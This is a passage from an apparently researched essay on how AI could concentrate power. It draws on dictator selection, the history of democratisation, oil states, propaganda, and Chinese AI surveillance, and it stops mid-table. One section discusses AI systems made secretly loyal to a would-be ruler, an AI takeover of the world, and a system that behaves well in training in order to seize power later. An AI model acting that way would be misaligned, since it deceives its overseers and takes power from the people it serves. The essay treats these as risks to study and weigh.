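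Dark traits might be common among dictators because people who have them are more likely to seek and win power. Power might also make people worse. Keeping dangerous people out of office would help if the main problem is who gains power, but if power corrupts, choosing a decent person is not enough, and we need to limit the power itself.

Selection can be very strong when a ruler has to win several struggles. Let p be the share of people with strongly malevolent traits, and suppose they are k times as likely as others to win each contest for power. After m contests, their share among the winners is:

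kᵐp / (kᵐp + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 1 per cent and k is 10, both invented figures. Malevolent people would make up 9 per cent of the winners after one contest, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. Stalin had to win three contests, against Trotsky, then Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then Bukharin.

Some experimental evidence suggests that power corrupts. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let volunteers divide real money between themselves and their followers. Volunteers with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Honest people behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Dividing small sums of money is very different from running a state, but the researchers controlled who got more power, which nobody can do with real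 rulers.

Jones and Olken looked for signs that power corrupts rulers over time. If it does, economic growth should recover more after the death of a long-serving ruler. Neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth changed after his death. This is only weak evidence against corruption, since a ruler could become crueller without damaging the economy.

King Leopold II of Belgium shows how much a ruler's conduct depends on the limits on his power. At home he was a constitutional monarch, and Belgium greatly widened the right to vote during his reign. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. His agents took hostages and burned villages to make people gather rubber, and millions may have died. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used this contrast to argue that institutions matter more than character. Leopold's character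 may still have mattered in the Congo, but in Belgium he had little opportunity to act on it.

AI could change which people win power. Someone who gained control of a country because its AI systems were secretly loyal to them might not have to build a mass movement or defeat a series of rivals. In the model above, fewer contests would mean weaker selection for malevolence. Technical foresight might also matter more, and the ability to intimidate colleagues less.

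But this route would still select for people who are willing to seize power illegitimately, and planting a hidden loyalty requires sustained deception. A head of state who used AI to stay in office would already have risen through ordinary politics. So it seems plausible that AI would weaken selection for cruelty, but much less likely that it would weaken selection for dishonesty.

### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

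Selection also matters to a debate about whether a human or an AI takeover of the world would be worse. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, though he calls his piece a rough research note.

Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it. Developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful and honest, and they can monitor a system in training far more closely than society monitors people. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than people do.

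He then considers which people and AI systems would actually seize power. People who do so are more likely to have dark traits and may be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely for AI. But if an AI system seizes power, its training has clearly gone wrong, and its values may be worse than expected. We also know so little about the values of future AI systems that the bad ones could be worse than the worst people, even if the average is better. Davidson replies that developers might fail to stop a system from seeking power but still give it broadly decent goals.

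He also expects AI systems to be more competent than people and so less likely to make catastrophic mistakes, for example when dealing with threats. He admits that a human ruler advised by AI could do equally well.

Readers on LessWrong, an online forum, raised several objections in the comments on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One is that a capable system could behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour would help it gain power later. If so, the pleasant behaviour of the models Davidson had in mind is weak evidence of what a system would do after a takeover. Another is that developers increasingly train AI systems on tasks with automatic rewards. Davidson accepts that this would encourage drives towards productivity, which could lead to a future with little of value to people.

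Several readers thought an AI takeover was much more likely to cause human extinction than a takeover by a human. One argued that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if only to be feared by them, so a human ruler would probably keep some alive. As long as people survive, their situation can improve. Another reader replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation, and that a ruler with AI workers and companions might not need anyone.

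Thousands of years of evidence about human rulers support Davidson's fear that one could be extremely cruel, but we have no such evidence about an AI takeover, so history can't show that an AI system would be better. His conclusion depends mainly on whether an AI's good behaviour in training reflects lasting values. If it doesn't, the risk of extinction is a strong reason to think an AI takeover would be worse, unless the human ruler could also make his regime permanent.

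### Would a secure ruler be less cruel?

Davidson also gives a reason to expect a human ruler to improve after a takeover. People often do terrible things to gain or keep power. Someone who already controlled the world and had enormous wealth would have less reason to do them.

Much of the evidence on when mass killing begins supports this. Harff cites work by Matthew Krain showing that genocides and politicides often follow abrupt changes of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. She also cites Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, who found that mass killing is most likely in civil wars where the regime faces a major armed challenge. A ruler without serious opponents would not have either of these reasons to kill.

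The deadliest regimes fit this explanation less well. Harff attributes the highest death tolls, including those in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to reshape society according to an ideology. Stalin had already defeated his main rivals when he forced Soviet peasants onto collective farms, causing the famine of 1932 and 1933. Mao had been in power for nine years and faced no civil war when he launched the Great Leap Forward.

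Greater security might therefore prevent many episodes of mass killing but a much smaller share of the deaths. It could even increase deaths if fear of a revolt or coup restrains an ideological ruler. After the famine, other Chinese leaders reversed much of the Great Leap Forward, and Mao had to accept a smaller role in economic policy for a time. A ruler who did not need his colleagues could have kept those policies in place.

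This is hard to test because no past dictator was completely secure. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police executed nearly 700,000 people, although no organised opposition was left that could have overthrown him. He may still have feared a plot by insiders or an uprising during a war. AI that reliably detected plots might have reduced that fear if it came from real uncertainty, but if it came from his personality, he might have trusted the AI no more than he trusted his generals.

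Leopold had little to fear from the people of the Congo, and his agents terrorised them because he wanted their labour. Machines that gathered rubber would have removed that motive for violence, but also his financial reason to keep the workers alive.

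## Did democracy spread because rulers needed workers and soldiers?

For most of recorded history, few people had any say in how their rulers governed them. Some writers on AI think this changed because rulers came to need ordinary people, and that it could change back if AI makes those people unnecessary. The argument has three steps:

1. Rulers and wealthy elites rarely share power unless they have to, so nearly all states in the five thousand years before 1800 were dictatorships.
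2. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, states came to depend on educated workers, taxpayers and mass armies. The people who supplied the labour, money and soldiers could demand the vote in return.
3. If AI can do the work and the fighting, rulers will no longer have to make that bargain.

### Four versions

Garfinkel set out an economic version of the argument in 2021, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landowners have good reason to fear voters, who can divide up an estate without much loss of output. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gain from tax-funded schools, and strikes and riots hurt them more than they hurt landowners. Garfinkel thinks full automation would reverse most of this. Machines could replace strikers and put down protests. Many people would live on welfare payments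 and have more reason to vote for redistribution, which would give the owners more reason to fear them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary people could lose power without anyone planning it. It distinguishes explicit control over the state, such as voting, from the implicit control people have because the state can't function without them. Each government has its own reasons to replace people with AI, such as lower costs or competition with other states, and each replacement weakens this implicit control a little. Elections might continue but matter less, for example if politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to understand them.

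Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse* compares AI to oil. A government that relies on oil money gains little from educating its people, and Drago and Laine expect the same of one that relies on taxes from AI companies. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI would also replace soldiers and officials, and because a country can't run out of it. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 per cent in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If corporate taxes approached those shares in a rich country, its government would be losing its financial reason to invest in people.

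In his 2026 review, von Knebel separates why elites first shared power from why democracies then lasted. Democracies have tended to win their wars, grow faster and handle information better than centrally planned states such as the Soviet Union. He expects automation to weaken most of these advantages too, and considers mass automation of labour and rising inequality the greatest threats. He also warns that modern democracy is so recent that there is little data to test these explanations.

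### Mass armies and the vote

Max Weber claimed that "the basis of democratization is everywhere purely military in character". *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the idea to AI. It argues that guns gave ordinary men the military importance that armoured horsemen once had, and that drones and robot soldiers could take it away. One commenter objected that infantry with pikes and guns could beat cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most men could vote.

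Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) explain in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that those early infantrymen fought in fairly small armies because large ones were too hard to supply. Food and ammunition had to travel by wagon, so armies lived mostly off the surrounding farmland, where a million men would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit, and the telegraph let generals command armies of that size. States could then put a tenth of their population under arms, which meant recruiting from nearly every class.

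Onorato and colleagues studied the size of armies in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when France became the first country to use railways on a large scale in war. They shrank after 1970, as cruise missiles made it possible to hit distant targets precisely. The study found no clear jump after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. Countries with more railway also mobilised a larger share of their people.

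Governments might have built railways because they wanted large armies, in which case railways would not be what made armies grow. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war often took over railways or influenced their routes, but rarely built more track. They have no similar answer for cruise missiles, so their explanation of why armies shrank is less certain.

This explains when rulers began to need millions of soldiers, but not whether those soldiers got the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni, in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, point out that many extensions of the vote came during or just after major wars. They argue that conscripts fight hard only if they expect to benefit from victory. A ruler can promise them a better life after the war, but he can break that promise once he no longer needs them. Giving them the vote makes the promise more believable. Britain fits this account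 well, since in 1918, with millions of men in uniform, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21.

The statistical evidence supports a narrower claim than Weber's. In *Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues found that conscription made countries more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime. They found no link between conscription and other kinds of democratisation. Rulers therefore seem more likely to have extended the vote in return for military service than out of a general fear of armed citizens, which should have led to wider reforms.

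Many states have also raised huge armies without giving their soldiers much say in government. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War and remained a dictatorship for another 46 years. Prussia conscripted men of every class throughout the nineteenth century, but until 1918 its electoral system gave rich men's votes far more weight than poor men's.

The decline of mass armies since 1970 is also a partial test of what happens when rulers stop needing soldiers. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and many other democracies later did the same. If democracy had depended mainly on mass armies, the number of democracies should have fallen, but it had roughly doubled by 2000. This suggests that automating the army would not, by itself, remove the reason for democracy. However, those states still needed workers and taxpayers, so we can't infer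 what would happen if they stopped needing people altogether.

### The threat of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue instead that elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave people the vote to avoid revolution. Von Knebel notes that Earl Grey, the prime minister who extended the British franchise in 1832, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

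Acemoglu and Robinson ask why frightened elites would give up power when they could simply offer higher wages or cheaper bread. They argue that crowds can threaten a government only occasionally, and that everyone expects the government to withdraw its concessions once the crowds have gone home.

A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let T be the yearly value to ordinary people of the policies they would vote for. Suppose a dictator grants these policies only in years when a revolt is possible, and that these are a share q of all years. People then receive qT a year on average. Let R be the yearly value of a revolution to them, after subtracting its costs. Temporary concessions are not enough, but the vote is, when:

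qT < R < T

Suppose T is 100 and R is 40. If a revolt is possible in one year out of ten, people expect only 10 a year from concessions, which is less than R, so the elite must offer the vote. If a revolt is possible in six years out of ten, concessions are worth 60, which is more than R, and the elite can keep its power. The vote is therefore most likely to spread when the threat is serious but rare. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong and permanent socialist movement, introduced social insurance without full democracy.

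AI-controlled police could make revolts rarer and leave those who revolt worse off. If R fell to 5 in the example, occasional concessions would be enough to prevent a revolt, even with only one dangerous year in ten. If revolt became impossible, the elite would not need to offer any concessions.

There is fairly good evidence that the threat mattered in Europe. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, when farm workers in England destroyed threshing machines that were taking their jobs. Constituencies close to the riots elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014) found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary unrest in neighbouring countries. But politicians had other motives besides fear. Britain's next major reform, in 1867, followed large demonstrations but also owed a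 good deal to Benjamin Disraeli's wish to outmanoeuvre the rival Liberals.

Von Knebel is more sceptical, partly because there is little correlation between democracy and how heavily armed a country's citizens are. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. He concludes that fear of revolt was probably not the main force behind modern democracy.

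Gun ownership seems a poor measure of that fear, since Chenoweth found that unarmed campaigns have succeeded more often than armed ones. *Who Revolts?* (2019), by the political scientists Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig, found that opposition movements around the world since 1900 were more likely to bring about democracy if industrial workers or the urban middle class dominated them, with the clearest evidence for industrial workers. This is bad news if labour loses its value, because strikers have power only while they are hard to replace.

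Some commenters on the LessWrong essay doubted that robots would let a government rule without its people's consent. They argued that no number of machines can protect mines and factories from a hostile population unless the government is willing to kill or expel most of it. If the economy no longer needed those people, the government's restraint would depend more on morality, foreign pressure and the risk that the security forces would refuse orders.

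### Workers and schools

Rulers needed workers long before they shared power with them. Egyptian pharaohs and American plantation owners depended on other people's labour and got it by force. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century and made workers much more valuable. In England, serfdom declined over the following century, but in much of eastern Europe landlords eventually responded to the labour shortage by tying peasants to the land. Workers have more bargaining power when rulers need them, but rulers also have a stronger reason to coerce them.

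Defenders of the argument can reply that industrial economies need skills and initiative, which are harder to extract by force. Literate workers are also easier to organise. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, were dictatorships that invested heavily in education to develop their economies, and both became democracies within about two generations. Singapore is a counterexample, with a highly educated workforce and the same ruling party since 1959.

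The history of schooling doesn't fit the theory very well. In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan used data covering 109 countries and 200 years to show that state-run primary schooling usually appeared about a century before democracy, and that in three-quarters of countries most people had access to it by the time the country became democratic. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, well before it industrialised.

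Kulveit and colleagues cite a related paper by Paglayan as evidence that states educate people because they depend on them. In that paper, she argues that rulers who had faced internal violence used schools to teach obedience. Those rulers still depended on people to comply, but that is different from needing skilled workers. An automated state might also keep its schools to teach obedience.

It is also unclear whether education leads to democracy. Educated countries are more democratic on average, but in a 2005 study covering only a few decades, Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors found that countries whose education levels rose faster did not become more democratic than others. Researchers also disagree about income. The political scientist Carles Boix found in 2011 that growth did encourage democracy when he used data reaching back to the early nineteenth century. If education and income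 take generations to affect democracy, democracy might also take generations to weaken after labour loses its value.

Von Knebel also points out that education pays off decades later and across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner gains little by supporting it. The theory therefore works only if somebody, usually the state, acts for employers as a group. It better explains why educated, democratic countries outcompeted others than why any particular elite gave up power.

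### Rulers who live on oil

Oil states are the closest existing examples of governments that don't depend on most of their people's work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries with larger oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil governments can keep taxes low and spend generously, which reduces demands for representation, and that they can pay for strong security forces. He also suggested that their people may grow richer without moving into the kinds of jobs that helped people elsewhere organise.

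In a separate test in 2004, Ross found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people received, but not when taxes simply rose. If the same pattern holds with AI, people might demand little from a government that taxed them lightly and still provided good services.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that Ross was comparing countries that differed in many other ways. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it had oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, to see whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. On the whole they did not, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

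Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that a change around 1980 is hidden in the long time series. Until the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change, they found that oil did hinder democracy after 1980, even in Haber and Menaldo's data.

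The reply is persuasive on timing, but it narrows the claim. Oil seems to have helped existing autocrats stay in power once the money went directly to them, but there is much less evidence that it turned established democracies into dictatorships. If AI profits go mainly to private companies, the nearest precedent may be the period before nationalisation, when oil companies had great influence of their own. A government that owned or tightly controlled its country's AI industry would be more like a modern oil state.

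Oil rulers also treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a serious threat of revolt win support by providing public services, and Oman's sultan had spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, because such a state could detect and defeat most rebellions.

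The Gulf monarchies show another limit to the argument. About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and both economies would stop without them. These workers have no vote and little bargaining power, because the state can deport them and hire others. Citizens do much less of the essential work but receive far more of the benefits. Workers' bargaining power therefore depends on how easily a ruler can replace them as well as on whether he needs them, and AI could make workers replaceable long before it makes them unnecessary.

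Norway is the standard example of a country that found oil and stayed democratic. All adults could vote there by 1913, and the country had an honest civil service and a free press before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. In 2019, Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

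Norway is the best evidence that good institutions can survive when a state has a large income that doesn't depend on workers. But about 70 per cent of Norway's state revenue comes from other sources, and its government needs educated workers as much as Sweden's does. No democracy has yet stopped needing its people's labour, so we can learn little about full automation even from Norway.

### Other reasons democracy may have spread

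Democracy may also have spread for reasons that have little to do with rulers' needs. These explanations lead to quite different expectations about AI.

| Why democracy spread | What to expect if labour loses its value |
| --- | --- |
| People came to believe they had a right to choose their rulers | Democracy lasts as long as enough people hold that belief and can act on it |
| Countries copied successful neighbours | It depends on whether democracies or autocracies prosper with AI |
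| Powerful democracies promoted it abroad | It depends on which states lead in AI, and what they want |
| Rulers needed local people's consent and knowledge to govern | Democracy weakens if AI gives rulers that knowledge |

Women's suffrage is hard to explain by military need. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime and without conscripting them. Women had already worked and paid taxes for centuries without getting the vote, so changing beliefs and well-organised campaigns probably mattered a great deal. Party competition also mattered, because politicians were more willing to support women's suffrage when they expected to win women's votes.

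Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* argues that foreign powers influence whether democracy spreads. Democracies multiplied among the Greek city-states when Athens was strong, and oligarchies when Sparta was. Communism spread with Soviet power in the early Cold War, and democracy later spread with the power of the United States and its allies. This complicates the explanation that rulers needed soldiers, because waves of democracy after major wars may reflect who won. West Germany, for example, became a democracy under Allied occupation, when it had no army.

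The political scientist David Stasavage, a co-author of the study of mass armies, thinks government by consent is much older than industry. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he says it emerged independently in many societies, including the Huron of North America, who governed themselves through councils. His book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) argues that it was most common where rulers had weak bureaucracies and people could easily move away. A ruler who didn't know how much his subjects produced had to ask them what they could pay. Early democracy tended to disappear as states grew larger and got better at monitoring production.

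If Stasavage is right, the usual base rate overstates how common dictatorship was, because it counts only large states and leaves out many societies that restrained their leaders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued that before farming, nearly all people lived in groups without dominant rulers, though more recent work suggests that some of those groups were quite unequal. But Stasavage's explanation is also a reason to worry about AI, because a government that could use it to measure every transaction and field would have even less need to consult anybody.

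### Can institutions outlive their causes?

Even if elites no longer have the reason they once had to grant the vote, people keep it until somebody abolishes elections or makes them meaningless. Anyone who tries risks losing office or going to prison if others resist. A group considering this faces the same coordination problem as coup plotters, at least while people still run the army, courts and civil service. The argument is therefore strongest if AI also replaces those people.

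*Why Democracies Survive* finds that, between 1920 and 2019, declining democracies survived more often than they broke down. It credits economic development and competition between political parties. As with Treisman's estimates, though, development may protect democracy less once wealth no longer depends on people's work. Party competition is more promising, because politicians out of office would still want fair elections even if nobody needed voters for anything but their votes.

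AI could also make elites more willing to tolerate democracy. Garfinkel suggests that if the economy became much larger, the rich might care less about losing part of their wealth, since they would still have more than they could use. He adds that automation could help protect vote counting and law enforcement from interference, although it could protect a dictatorship's institutions too. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) thinks that AI could increase inequality and social tension, but that growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may limit the damage.

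David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is more pessimistic. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that free protest is tolerable today partly because most people have jobs. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population were free all day, he thinks governments would have to restrict protest to keep functioning. People who all relied on the same public money might also come to see each other's political influence as a threat. This seems possible but far from certain. Retired people already have free time and depend on public money, and democracies have responded mostly by protecting their pensions.

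Duvenaud also draws a comparison with kings, who once owned nearly everything and ended up as figureheads. Britain's monarch can still legally refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708. Voters could lose their influence similarly, with elections still held on schedule while AI systems and the people who control them make the important decisions. British monarchs lost their power over centuries, though, and kept a comfortable income because Parliament chose to keep paying them.

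A slow decline would give voters time to react while they still had some power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment and identifies a shared assumption that technological progress continues without interruption. That is a big assumption in a democracy, where people losing their jobs can vote for governments that tax, slow or redirect automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that did so might fall behind its rivals, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

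Voters could also claim a share of the income from AI before they lose their bargaining power, as Norwegians did with oil. Norway's parliament set up its fund in 1990, before most of the money arrived. But a law that promises people an income has the problem Acemoglu and Robinson identified, which is that a later government can repeal it. People who can no longer strike, fight or revolt would have only their votes and the courts to stop the repeal.

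## Have communication and surveillance technologies strengthened dictators?

A ruler who still needs his people can try to change what they believe or identify early who might resist. 80,000 Hours worries that AI could help dictators watch their populations closely enough to stay in power indefinitely. Radio and the internet raised similar fears, as well as hopes that they would free people. Economists and political scientists have since measured some of the effects of these earlier technologies.

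### Radio in Germany

German radio is a good test because control of the stations changed. They broadcast almost no politics until 1929, when the government added political news that favoured its own side and gave the Nazis no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the Nazis then controlled the radio for the five weeks before the March election.

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares the Nazi vote over five elections in places that could receive radio broadcasts and places that could not. It calculates the signal in each town from the power and position of the transmitters and the terrain in between, then estimates how the party would have done without radio.

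| Election | Who controlled the radio | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1930 | The elected government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

These estimates suggest that radio reduced the Nazi vote before Hitler took office, contrary to the claim by Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without it.

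Radio added 2.9 percentage points to the Nazi vote in March 1933, about a quarter of the party's gain since November. The Nazis and their nationalist allies together won 52 per cent, so without radio they might have narrowly missed a majority. But Hitler was already chancellor and the police were arresting Communist leaders, so falling short might not have stopped him.

Radio also affected how people behaved under the dictatorship. Where the signal was stronger, Germans sent more anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and the authorities deported more Jews before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary people. The effect was largest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether townspeople had attacked Jews during the Black Death. In places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history, the broadcasts reduced both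 letters and deportations. Propaganda can therefore backfire among listeners who already disagree with it.

### Radio in Rwanda

Extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority founded the radio station RTLM in 1993, with the president's backing. During the 1994 genocide, its broadcasters urged Hutus to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Rwanda is hilly, so some villages could receive the station while others nearby could not.

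In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used this variation to estimate how many people joined the killing because of RTLM. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted in each village, about 509,000 in all, and attributed roughly 51,000 of these cases, or 10 per cent, to the station. A second station that did not call for killing had no such effect, so the cause was RTLM's broadcasts rather than access to radio in general.

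The effect on organised killers was much larger. His figures imply that RTLM accounted for about 22,000 of the 77,000 people prosecuted for militia violence (29 per cent), but only about 7 per cent of the others prosecuted. About 16,000 of those 22,000 joined because neighbouring villages had reception. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face.

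This evidence has two weaknesses. People who could receive the station may not have listened to it, and prosecutions may not match who took part. Even if the estimate is right, about 458,000 people would still have joined the genocide without RTLM.

### Failed predictions about the internet

Since 2000, China has built the world's most extensive system of online censorship, and the Communist Party is still in power. Ronald Reagan had predicted in 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism, and Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail jelly to a wall.

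Pessimists have been wrong too, at least for a time. The writer Evgeny Morozov argued in *The Net Delusion*, published in January 2011, that the internet was helping dictators more than their opponents. Within weeks, protesters who had organised partly on Facebook forced out Hosni Mubarak, although he had cut off Egypt's internet to stop them. Morozov's warning looked more accurate after 2013, when the Egyptian army took power again and began arresting people for what they posted.

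Research on Russia helps explain why both sides could find support. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network, during the protests of 2011. VK had spread early in cities that happened to have sent more students to its founder's university while he studied there, which let the economists separate the network's effect from other differences between cities. They found that a 10 per cent increase in VK use raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. VK seems to have made protests easier to organise rather than turned people against the government, since its users were, if anything, more supportive of it.

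VK's founder, Pavel Durov, left in 2014 after saying he had refused to give the security service data on Ukrainian protesters. Owners close to the Kremlin took over, and Russian police have since used many people's VK posts to prosecute them. As with German radio, the technology stayed much the same, but its political effect changed with its owner.

The optimists also assumed that people would look for uncensored news once they could get it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving university students in Beijing free software to bypass the censors. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Students who were also encouraged for a few months to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards. Censorship can therefore succeed without blocking everything, as long as most people never learn what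 the blocked news contains.

These cases suggest that a communication technology helps whoever controls it. Control matters when the technology first spreads, because a movement can use an independent network before the government learns to control it. But whoever has control early may not keep it. The radio stations that helped the Nazis had developed under a democracy.

### Informers in East Germany

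Surveillance is more one-sided than communication. Protesters can organise on a social network, but they can't make much use of a secret police file.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, more than one for every hundred people. Its district offices recruited informers at different rates, so *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) estimates the effects of the spying by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, were more often unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed.

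Distrust is useful to a dictator because people are slow to organise with neighbours who might report them. But the Stasi did not save the East German regime. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not help. The leadership could learn from informers who was protesting, but it still needed people who were willing to shoot the protesters.

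The comparison between counties measures the harm to the people under surveillance, which outlasted the regime. It cannot show whether the regime would have fallen sooner without the Stasi, because every county had the same government.

### Digital surveillance in China

A dictator who can't tell his opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population content or repress people more or less at random. The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that digital surveillance lets him arrest his opponents and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties as they adopted digital surveillance under the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme. After adopting it, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. If he is right, surveillance can make people worse off even if the police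 never take an interest in them.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on AI. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts and the records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. It uses these data to test whether unrest leads police to buy AI, whether the AI reduces unrest, and whether the purchases lead to more innovation.

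**Buying AI after unrest.** When unrest in a Chinese prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. That is about 0.7 more contracts after 18 more events. Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest predicted from the local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

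**Less unrest after buying AI.** Simply comparing prefectures would be misleading, because those with the most unrest buy the most AI. The study therefore asks whether weather that usually brings unrest brings less of it where the police already have more AI. The main result is roughly:

U = 0.92W − 0.01A − 0.23WA + other factors

In a prefecture whose police had an average stock of AI at the end of the previous quarter, unrest rises by 0.92 standard deviations when the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to it. If the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rises by only 0.69, a quarter less. Beraja and colleagues put the reduction at about half where police had bought both AI and new cameras, while cameras alone made no difference.

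**Suppliers innovated more.** Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many were for commercial customers. These companies were also about three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won other government contracts in similar places. A likely reason is that police work gave them revenue and large amounts of data.

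Together, the three results describe a loop in which spending on repression funds better AI, which makes repression easier. This bears on the argument that dictatorships eventually fall behind freer rivals, because in this industry a dictatorship's fear of its own people seems to have helped it keep up. Beraja and colleagues compare this to Soviet aerospace, though the Soviet example also shows that success in one field doesn't guarantee a healthy economy. They could not check whether facial recognition drew talent and money away from other fields.

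### How far the Chinese results go

The second result matters most for the durability of dictatorships but is the least certain. The margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. In average weather, more AI made almost no difference to unrest (the 0.01 in the equation). So the study is evidence that AI reduces surges of unrest, not that it lowers unrest in general.

Unlike the weather, the amount of AI a prefecture had was not close to random. A prefecture that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informers or settled more grievances. Beraja and colleagues found that AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Allowing for police hiring also hardly changed the result. But the researchers couldn't check everything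 else that local officials might have done.

Their data on unrest come from news reports, which could be a problem if the prefectures with the most AI are also the best at keeping unrest out of the news. They reply that Chinese censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive events. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats.

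Less unrest in a prefecture also does not necessarily mean that the regime will last longer. Most dictators who lost power lost it to insiders, whom the study does not cover. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

### AI systems in democracies and autocracies

Democracies buy similar tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems from planning to daily use, using audits, procurement notices, leaked material and investigative reporting.

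| System | Where | Purpose | Some of what they found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
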